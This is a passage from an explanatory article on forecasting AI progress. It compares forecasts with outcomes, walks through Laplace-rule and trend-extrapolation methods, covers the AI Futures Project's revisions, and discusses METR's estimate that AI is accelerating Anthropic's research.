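Both groups were surprised, and the superforecasters, who had been chosen for their accuracy, were more surprised than the domain experts. Across all the resolved questions, however, the two groups were nearly equal in accuracy. The participants also did not expect every technology to develop slowly. They thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would be much cheaper by 2024 than it was. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50.

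Individual participants also failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical member's, but it did not clearly beat the formula. The choice of questions somewhat favored the formula, because many concerned rare events or slow-changing quantities.

Newer forecasts of AI progress have been similarly cautious. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a LEAP panel member and a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with events. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of difficult programming problems. Annualised revenue is the current rate of income scaled to a full year.

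| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | About 3 hours (most panellists), 6 hours (Todd) | Just over 3 hours by May 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most panellists) | 5.7% |
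| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two sets of problems were higher than most of the panel's, so the typical panellist was less accurate. Todd expected AI to score 97 percent on FrontierMath in 2030, and it got within three points of that more than three years early. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of fast AI progress, predicted that the largest company would have revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies combined by the end of that year may have been too high.

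Todd traces the errors to two causes. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether this would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued. Todd also assumed that progress would add a fixed number of points to a score each year, when it was closer to multiplying the score. If a model's score rises from 2 percent to 4 percent in the first year, adding two points a year gives 8 percent after three years, while doubling every year gives 16 percent. The doubling has to slow down as scores approach 100 percent, but it makes a large difference while they are low.

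People who already expected rapid progress did better. At the start of 2025, 421 people, mostly readers of the AI Digest newsletter and its posts on X, forecast AI's results for that year. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, under the strict definition. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes. They forecast 40 percent on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7 percent. Their forecasts were too low for a test of professional cybersecurity skills (62 percent forecast, 82 percent actual) and simple computer use (60 forecast, 72.6 actual), and too high for fixing real software problems (88 forecast, 80.9 actual). Their FrontierMath forecast for December 2025 was higher than the one Todd made months later for December 2026.

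Even this group badly underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI considered whether people had confused annualised revenue with the total for the year, or had started from an outdated figure, but neither could explain the whole error. Revenue had grown about 4.8 times in a year, while many forecasters had assumed it would double or triple.

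Forecasters have often, but not always, underestimated AI progress. Piper and a co-author conclude in a post that language models surprised machine-learning researchers and superforecasters in both 2022 and 2023. But Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which looked back in 2023 at researchers' 2016 forecasts for 32 AI milestones, judged them "just right" on the whole. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, found that participants in a Metaculus forecasting tournament with prize money underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research output and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

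### How mathematics surprised nearly everyone

The largest recent error was in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. According to Todd, the median answer was about 2054, a wait of about 29 years. In September 2026, 21 months after the survey, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that its AI agents had found. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

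The researchers' median forecast was 2054, but they may still have thought 2026 was possible. Someone who gives an event an even chance of happening within 29 years, and assumes the same chance each year until it happens, gives it about a 4 percent chance in the first 21 months. Most of the researchers probably gave less than that, because an AI that struggled with hard exam problems in 2024 seemed likely to need some years of improvement first.

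LEAP's experts were closer. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that their median forecast in 2025 was a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Assuming the same chance every year, the probability would reach 50 percent in about 2036 or 2037. The question was easier than the one in the researchers' survey because it also counted substantial help.

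A quarter of the experts gave at least 81 percent and another quarter gave 30 percent or less, according to Sarma and colleagues. Under squared-error scoring, where lower is better, a forecast of 81 percent scores 0.04, 60 percent scores 0.16, and 30 percent scores 0.49. But the score doesn't depend on how early the event came. Even an 81 percent chance, spread evenly over the years to 2040, implies only about a 10 percent chance within the first year, so the more confident experts were probably also surprised by the date.

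Todd had given a 7 percent chance of such a solution by December 2027, partly because Todd expected a long delay between AI solving FrontierMath problems, which have known answers, and AI having new ideas. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, became one of the few people to predict the progress. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

Armstrong and Sotala explained in 2012 why such dates are hard to predict. People can estimate how long a job will take if it needs only money and steady work, which they called "grind". People are much worse at estimating when someone will have a new insight, and mathematicians seldom try. Armstrong and Sotala's example was the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved. The same argument applies to superintelligence if it requires new ideas as well as more computing power. Those ideas could take decades to find, or AI could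 find them quickly.

### Company leaders' dates

The heads of AI companies have tended to give dates that were slightly too early. Todd suggests reading their forecast of six months as six to 18 months. Over the past 18 months, this would have worked better than relying on superforecasters, who expected progress to be slower than it was.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives the leaders a worse record. As of September 2026, the website had settled five predictions, four of them as missed. Three of the misses came from heads of AI companies: Musk's prediction about the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Dario Amodei's that AI would soon write 90 percent of code. The one correct prediction was that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025, which the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had backed in a bet with Paul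 Christiano.

A score of one in five is weak evidence about forecasters in general, because the site picks "the loudest public predictions". Some of its grades are also questionable. For example, it counts Hinton's prediction as the fourth miss based on the number of working radiologists, rather than how well AI reads scans.

How accurate Amodei's forecast about AI-written code looks depends heavily on how lateness is judged. Keenable gives his deadline as three to six months, and the forecast clearly missed it across the software industry. By December 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. Anyone who had taken the forecast as a sign of where those companies were heading would have been better prepared than someone who dismissed it.

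Todd's correction may not work for longer forecasts. Musk's prediction, made in April 2024, allowed about 20 months. Multiplying that by one to three, as Todd does with six-month forecasts, gives a range from the end of 2025 to April 2029. Nobody has tested the correction over such periods, and a forecast of superintelligence may be wrong for reasons that don't affect forecasts of the next model release. The leaders' January 2025 predictions of AGI in two to five years won't start to come due until January 2027.

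### Where forecasters expected little change

Most forecasters did not expect AI to have large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd judges that they were right. In 2025 Todd wrote that most of the economy would probably continue "pretty much as normal for a while". This is compatible with the underestimates of company revenue, because $100 billion a year is enormous revenue for two young companies but only about a third of one percent of the roughly $30 trillion US economy.

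The AI Digest's forecasters even overestimated one social effect. They expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6 percent did. Forecasters can evidently know that AI will improve quickly and still misjudge how quickly people will react.

### From test scores to a date for superintelligence

In the AI Digest survey, participants who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate in their forecasts for 2025 as those who expected it later. The people with later dates did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be chance. The survey therefore gives little support for finding the people who forecast benchmarks best and adopting their dates for superintelligence.

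This makes sense, because a date for superintelligence depends on more than the speed of progress on tests. Two people can both expect AI to score 95 percent on a programming test next year but disagree about what follows. One thinks an AI with that score could soon run a research laboratory, and the other thinks it would still fail at long projects with vague goals. Next year's score cannot settle their disagreement. Epoch AI names Erdil as someone who expects strong benchmark results and still gives late dates.

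The 2022 tournament supports the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions and their views on long-term risks, including the risk from AI.

A single surprise is weak evidence that someone is badly calibrated. A perfectly calibrated person who gives 5 percent to each of 20 unrelated events has about a 64 percent chance of seeing at least one of them happen, and commentators will remember that one. If a researcher gave AI a 4 percent chance of solving a Millennium problem by September 2026, the outcome counts against that researcher, but only many more forecasts could show whether their 4 percent estimates are usually too low.

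The four AI results in the tournament are closer to one large surprise than four separate ones, because rapid improvement in language models raised all the scores together. Treating the results as independent would make the evidence look stronger than it is, since the superforecasters' probabilities would then imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500.

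Researchers and superforecasters underestimated language models in 2022 and 2023, LEAP's panellists underestimated benchmark scores in 2025 and 2026, and almost everyone underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. Because these errors run in the same direction across different years, they are fairly good evidence that such groups underestimate how fast AI's abilities grow. That is a reason to move their dates for superintelligence earlier, but it does not show by how much. AI's success on FrontierMath three years ahead of forecasts does not justify moving a forecast of AGI from 2050 to 2047, since a system could master every such problem and still lack some other ability that AGI requires.

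The tournament's forecasts of AGI are still unresolved. Participants estimated when Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median probability was 1 percent by 2030 and 20.5 percent by 2050, while the domain experts, of whom only five answered, gave 9 percent and 46 percent. If Bostrom affirms it by 2030, the experts will have given that outcome nine times the probability the superforecasters did. If he does not, the superforecasters will have given that outcome 99 percent and the experts 91 percent, which is too small a difference to show which group forecast AGI better.

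## How is a date calculated, and why does it keep moving?

Forecasters can calculate a date by counting how many years people have tried and failed to build AGI, or by measuring how fast AI is improving and extending the trend. Counting failed years gives dates that barely move each year but range over centuries. Extending a trend can give a date only a few years away, but that date may shift by a year or more when a new model comes out or when someone changes an assumption that nobody can check yet. The AI Futures Project extends trends, and its dates moved earlier with each new forecast it published in April, August and November 2026.

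### Counting years without success

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the sun has a fixed but unknown chance of rising each day, started by treating every possible chance as equally likely, and updated after each sunrise. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson applied the same rule to AGI, counting each year of research as one failed attempt. Davidson defined AGI as AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

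After s years without success, Laplace's rule gives a 1/(s + 2) chance of success in the next year. The chance of failure is therefore (s + 1)/(s + 2) that year, (s + 2)/(s + 3) the year after if the first also fails, and so on. Multiplying these fractions over n years cancels most of the terms and leaves (s + 1)/(s + n + 1), the chance that every year fails. The chance of success within n years is therefore n/(s + n + 1).

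Davidson counted from 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field. By 2020, 64 years had passed without AGI, which gave a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036. The table shows the same calculation updated to 2026. It also shows the result of counting from 2012, when a neural network's success in an image-recognition contest set off the current wave of research.

| Counting from | Failed years by 2026 | Chance within 10 years | 50 percent chance after | 90 percent chance after |
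|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 70 | 12% | 71 years (2097) | 639 years (2665) |
| 2012 | 14 | 40% | 15 years (2041) | 135 years (2161) |

The choice of starting year moves the median by 56 years, and the rule gives no way to choose the right one. The year when the probability reaches 90 percent is always nine times as far away as the median, because n is 9(s + 1) instead of s + 1. Every failed year makes it more plausible that the yearly chance is tiny, which can mean a wait of centuries.

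Davidson thought the plain rule far too optimistic for a project as ambitious as AGI. Applied in 1956, it would have given AGI a 50 percent chance in the first year of research and a 91 percent chance within ten years. The ten-year figure also depends on the arbitrary choice to count each year as one attempt. It falls to 83 percent if an attempt lasts two years and rises to 99 percent if it lasts a month.

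Davidson's own method lets the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year. Davidson favoured a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, based on comparable cases such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is openly trying to build. With a value of 1 in 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 dropped from 20 percent to 4 percent.

An attempt can also be a fixed percentage increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI systems, rather than a year. A decade of heavy investment then contains many attempts, and Davidson's central estimate rises to 15 percent. Davidson combined several such versions, gave some weight to AGI being impossible, and arrived at an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. Other inputs that Davidson found plausible gave 1 to 18 percent by 2036.

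None of these versions accounts for what AI can already do, so ChatGPT and the Navier–Stokes proof don't change the result. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the chance of AGI in the next year was 1 in 364 in 2020 and is 1 in 370 in 2026, because the formula's only new input is six more years without AGI. Davidson knew this and offered the result as a starting point for people to adjust. He thought the omission made the near-term figures too high, because the AI of the time fell far short of AGI. By 2026 it probably makes them too low.

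### Extending a trend

Trend extrapolation uses the evidence that Davidson left out. On 20 April 2026, the best AI model had a time horizon of 1.5 hours on software tasks, at 80 percent success. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI could take over programming once its time horizon reached one working year, or about 2,000 hours. The time horizon would then have to double 10.4 times. If the forecaster thinks AI needs three working years, or 6,000 hours, it would have to double 12 times.

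| Time horizon needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours | October 2029 | January 2031 |
| 6,000 hours | April 2030 | October 2031 |

According to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo changed two inputs to his forecast within a few months. He shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months to four and lowered the requirement from three years to one. On a simple exponential curve, these changes move the date from October 2031 to October 2029. The faster doubling accounts for 18 months of the change and the lower requirement for the other six.

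The dates also depend on the starting point. If the calculation starts from the 3 hours and 6 minutes that METR reported for the Mythos preview on 8 May, the earliest date in the table becomes June 2029 and the latest becomes May 2031. One new model therefore made the dates four or five months earlier.

METR's measurements leave considerable room for error. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 for time horizons at 50 percent success fell from 165 days to 131. That drop is nearly the same as the difference between the table's two columns. The new set has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest.

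Measurements become less certain as models approach the limit of the test. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in mid-January that the best time horizon at 50 percent success would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026. In early March, she called this much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), because Claude Opus 4.6 had already been measured at about 12 hours. But the 95 percent confidence interval for that measurement ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. This twelvefold range is about 3.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, the measurement error alone equals more than a year of progress.

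The trend could also slow down. *METR Time Horizons* calculates from recent models that time horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, but includes a scenario in which the doubling time returns to the older seven months by the end of 2026. If the doubling time had been seven months from April onward, time horizons would reach 2,000 hours in May 2032 and 6,000 hours in April 2033.

### When each doubling is faster than the last

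Many forecasters expect time horizons to grow faster than exponentially. Going from two-year projects to four-year projects may require fewer new skills than going from one-hour projects to two-hour projects. An AI that could finish a project of any length would have an infinite time horizon. AI may also speed up the research that improves it.

In the table, the starting point is 1.5 hours in April 2026, the first doubling takes four months, and each later doubling is a fixed percentage shorter than the one before.

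| Each doubling is shorter by | First three doublings take | 2,000 hours by | Any length by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.0 months | October 2029 | Never |
| 5% | 11.4 months | January 2029 | December 2032 |
| 10% | 10.8 months | July 2028 | August 2029 |
| 15% | 10.3 months | February 2028 | July 2028 |

If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, the doublings take 4 months, 3.6, 3.24 and so on, and infinitely many of them add up to only 40 months. The curve therefore reaches infinity in August 2029. Choosing 5 percent instead of 15 moves the date by more than four years but changes the total length of the first three doublings by only about five weeks. METR's measurements are far too imprecise to show such a small difference, so the forecaster has to choose the percentage largely by judgement.

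A steepening curve also makes the starting point matter much less. In the 10 percent case, if the best AI in April 2026 could manage only one-second tasks, AI would still reach 2,000-hour tasks by about May 2029, only ten months later than in the table. With a constant doubling time, the same change would delay the date by more than four years.

titotal, who later explained the error in the LEAP report, attacked the model behind *AI 2027* on this point in June 2025. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* argued that the steepening curve had little justification and largely determined the result, and that a graph the group had shared did not match its own model. The group accepted that the graph was wrong. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compare later results with both versions. Time horizons had advanced at 1.04 times the pace of a central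 path from the April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the path on the mistaken graph.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had not fully trusted the model either. The model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, an AI somewhat stronger than an automated coder, but his own median was 2030 because the model might have unknown flaws. His later date answers the complaint that the authors simply believed their model, but it does not provide better evidence for the shape of the curve. The August 2026 update lists disagreement about that shape as a major weakness of forecasts based on time horizons.

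### AI 2027 and its revisions

The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion was 2027 when the project began in the summer of 2024, but had moved to 2028 by publication. *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the team kept the scenario's dates because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, and "because it would be annoying to change". Other team members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, and the post suggests reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast" one.

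The group's later forecasts cover several milestones. The lowest is the automated coder, which a company would value more than its human programmers. The superhuman AI researcher is a higher bar. A company would rather rely on it alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is the group's version of AGI, and could automate all white-collar work. The group places superintelligence beyond TED-AI.

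In December 2025 the group replaced its old model with the AI Futures Model. The table shows the median dates two authors have given for an automated coder since then. These dates include each author's own adjustments to the model's result.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

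The April revision followed a faster METR trend and new results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo lowered the required time horizon because Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. He and his colleagues also cited the growth of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which, nine months after its release, was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year.

In August the group described its timelines as only slightly shorter. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives the full ranges for three authors.

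| Author | 10 percent by | 50 percent by | 90 percent by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The authors worked together, shared their evidence and used the same model. Yet Kokotajlo was 90 percent sure that an automated coder would exist by April 2030, while Lifland thought the chance was little better than even. The date by which Lifland was 90 percent sure was 40 years later. Outsiders who cite only Kokotajlo's median leave out most of the group's uncertainty.

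The August update also introduced a new way to calculate the date. It starts from coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the method tracks the uplift minus 1 and assumes this difference doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

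The current uplift is very hard to measure. Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold speed-up in an April survey, and the group derived a doubling time of about 3.5 months from their answers over time. Counting from August, those inputs give a date of May 2027. At the other extreme, Kokotajlo treated an uplift of 1.04, from a METR experiment, as roughly the lowest possible figure. With a doubling time of five months, that gives spring 2030.

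METR has warned about both kinds of evidence. In a February update, METR (2026) said its experiment probably understated the benefit of AI, because more and more developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task had taken. Surveys probably overstate the benefit. When METR (2026) asked technical workers in the spring, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR (2026) also found that an Anthropic staff survey in the company's February risk report provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

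The group's third method extrapolates the growth of AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo got similar dates from all three methods (time horizons, coding uplift and revenue), which the group found somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the inputs for all three. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, although Lifland had already seen the output of the simple uplift model. They acknowledged that they might have favoured inputs that supported their existing views.

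### How well the scenario has held up

The group has also used *AI 2027* as a forecasting tool, by comparing the pace of actual progress with the pace in the scenario. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65 percent as fast as predicted. By July, with more data, the estimate was about 75 percent, and the August update gave a range of 70 to 90 percent.

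The results varied by measure. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85 percent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, but the best score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, while the scenario predicted that a leading company would be worth that much in June.

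Dividing the scenario's time spans by the pace of progress gives the new dates. The scenario's rapid phase starts in January 2027, 21 months after publication, and ends in December 2027. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, so the phase starts in December 2027 and ends in mid-2029. At 75 percent, it runs from August 2027 to December 2028. Ten percentage points move the start by four months and the end by about six. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. Allowing for that at the 65 percent pace, they estimated that the phase would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

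Some figures in the overall percentage matter more to the forecast than others. A company's valuation is weak evidence of whether AI can do research. The speed-up in AI research matters most for an intelligence explosion. In February it was behind the scenario, mainly because its authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. By November they thought the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario.

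### METR's report on Anthropic

They changed their minds mainly because of a report published on 5 November. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the staff interviewed about fifteen employees, studied internal data, and took no payment.

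METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one scale. Since October 2025, scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

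Lifland, Kokotajlo and others on the team took this to mean that AI was progressing about 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would, which is roughly 2 to the power of 0.8. The same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.4 for METR's less likely values of 1.3 and 3. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the group's most aggressive, had put the chance of a figure of 1.7 or more in November 2026 at less than 4 percent (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

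For progress to accelerate 1.7-fold, researchers have to speed up by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why, using a doubling as the example. AI progress comes from both better methods and more computing power. If each used to contribute half, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double.

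Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model these matter equally, so the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, and doubling the rate takes four times the labour. The easiest improvements also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra roughly estimates the present speed-up at about tenfold. If the speed-up keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

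EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR gave little weight to informal polls of Anthropic's staff because people had not thought hard about their answers. Estimates in those polls went as high as twelvefold, which seems to support Cotra's figure, but the article also reports that the staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed.

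### The November forecasts

In the November update, Kokotajlo and his co-authors all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028, and the others expected it later.

Lifland and colleagues checked these dates with several simple calculations. Extending the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its ability to choose promising experiments, gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks it had automated gave late 2027, and extending self-reported speed-ups gave mid-2028. A toy model by Tom Davidson, who once estimated an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036, gave superintelligence in about a year if AI can keep accelerating its own progress through better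 software alone.

Most of these calculations use data from Anthropic, and several rely on the same recent acceleration, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If that acceleration turns out to be smaller or temporary, most of the dates will move later together.

The group also went back to its August model, which runs many simulations with different inputs, and kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate of a 1.7-fold acceleration in November. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those runs was February 2027. The dates were later when the runs also had to match an estimated 1.2-fold acceleration in May, because runs that reach 1.7 in November usually speed up faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 over those months.

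Filtering the runs this way treats METR's estimate as more certain than METR does. Suppose the August model was right to give a 4 percent chance of an acceleration of at least 1.7, and METR's evidence is eight times as likely if the acceleration is that high as if it is lower. The odds then rise from 4:96 to 32:96, or a 25 percent chance. The evidence would have to be 24 times as likely to raise the chance to 50 percent. Someone who already doubted the August model could reasonably put the chance higher than this calculation does, and its authors now say that it was wrong. They have several possible explanations but no firm conclusion.

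### Objections to the evidence

Outsiders cannot fully check METR's estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it redacted the material to avoid helping other AI developers. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of possible obstacles.

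The public figures also depend on how METR analysed them. Other reasonable choices gave accelerations from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave a lower figure of 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic started from an unusually slow pace or because other companies' models are tuned more closely to the tests.

Another question is whether the acceleration will last. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a single jump with the Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fitted well. METR had rejected a jump with no lasting acceleration, but a jump plus a smaller acceleration gives later dates. The acceleration may also have begun for reasons other than AI doing research. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models,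 which work through a problem step by step before answering. METR thought that factors other than AI had contributed to the gains of late 2025.

Even a lasting acceleration on well-specified tasks may not carry over to research as a whole. METR published its next set of results, with longer and more open-ended tasks, on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress remained exponential on tasks where a computer could check the answer. But when AI models designed new tests for AI, METR's staff considered none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

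Training methods may explain the difference. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check each attempt. This method is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

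These weaknesses are compatible with METR's estimate. AI can make human researchers much faster by writing code and running experiments while people still supply the important ideas, and METR reported that AI had not yet done any major, high-impact training work on its own. But a superhuman AI researcher has to work without people, so the forecast for 2027 assumes that AI will soon become much better at open-ended research, as well as at the well-specified work it already does.

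In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compares forecasts with data on the use of AI inside OpenAI and Google. Naam finds that time horizons on real work at 80 percent success are 33 and 41 times shorter than extrapolations of METR's measure imply, and more than 110 times shorter than in the original *AI 2027* scenario. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if both time horizons doubled every four months, real work would lag the tests by about 20 months. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew more slowly than this between June and October, which would mean the lag is increasing.

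### Good updating or a fragile model

Forecasters should change their minds when they learn something, so a date that keeps moving is not in itself a bad sign. Even another year without AGI is evidence. Under Laplace's rule, each such year moves the median date two years later, because one year has passed and the median remaining wait has grown by a year.

However, forecasters should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. If they expect to announce an earlier date next month, they already have a reason to announce it now. By this standard, the AI Futures Project's record looks reasonable. Kokotajlo's dates moved later from 2024 to the end of 2025 and earlier three times in 2026. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, three in a row would all go the same way a quarter of the time. Other forecasters changed direction too. In 2025, Redwood Research's *My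 AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* lowered its estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research before 2028, because progress that year had not been unusually fast.

Mowshowitz argues that many people revised their dates too late in 2026. Anthropic had estimated at least a 1.5-fold speed-up when it released Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report, and staff at AI companies had been saying for months that progress was accelerating. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes how Anthropic's August report had also come close to METR's conclusion. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. Anyone who took these statements seriously would have moved their dates in August or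 September and had less to change in November.

A report that confirms what companies had already said should not move a forecast by more than a year unless the forecaster had good reason to distrust the companies. One such reason is that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and might benefit from a reputation for rapid progress, so confirmation from METR, which is independent, adds some evidence. Mowshowitz made only minor changes to his forecast after the report and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent.

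A model is fragile if its date depends heavily on inputs that the evidence cannot pin down. The trend calculations are fragile in this way. If each doubling takes 5 percent less time than the last, instead of 10 percent, an unlimited time horizon arrives more than three years later, and no existing test could tell the two rates apart. Estimates of coding uplift that the group considered possible also gave dates three years apart. Because the group publishes its inputs, outsiders can find these weak points and see whether a revision came from new data or from a new assumption. In April, most of the change in the simple exponential's date came from METR's faster trend, while the lower requirement for an automated coder was a judgement prompted by one impressive model.

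In the August update, the group also clarified that all its dates assume the fastest technically feasible development. Its supplementary materials had implied that the dates allowed for government action and other delays, but the authors had not thought much about such delays, and some had explicitly assumed there would be none. Dates from before and after August may therefore not be strictly comparable.

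The end of 2027 will test the November forecast, but perhaps not clearly. Whether an AI counts as a superhuman AI researcher depends on a choice between AI and human researchers that companies are unlikely to face, and a company could keep such a system secret for months. The group's more measurable predictions, such as those for revenue and scores on particular tests, will show sooner whether progress is keeping up with its model.

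## Why do forecasters avoid naming a single year?

Better surveys and models would narrow the range of dates, but most forecasters would still decline to name a single year. Their reasons include arithmetic, the vagueness of the milestone, the effect of human decisions on timing, and outsiders' limited information.

### Even a perfect model spreads its probability

Suppose a forecaster knew that superintelligence had a 20 percent chance of arriving in 2027 and, if it had not yet arrived, the same chance in each later year.

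| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 16% | 36% |
| 2029 | 12.8% | 48.8% |
| 2030 | 10.2% | 59% |
| 2031 | 8.2% | 67.2% |
| 2036 | 2.7% | 89.3% |
| 2037 | 2.1% | 91.4% |

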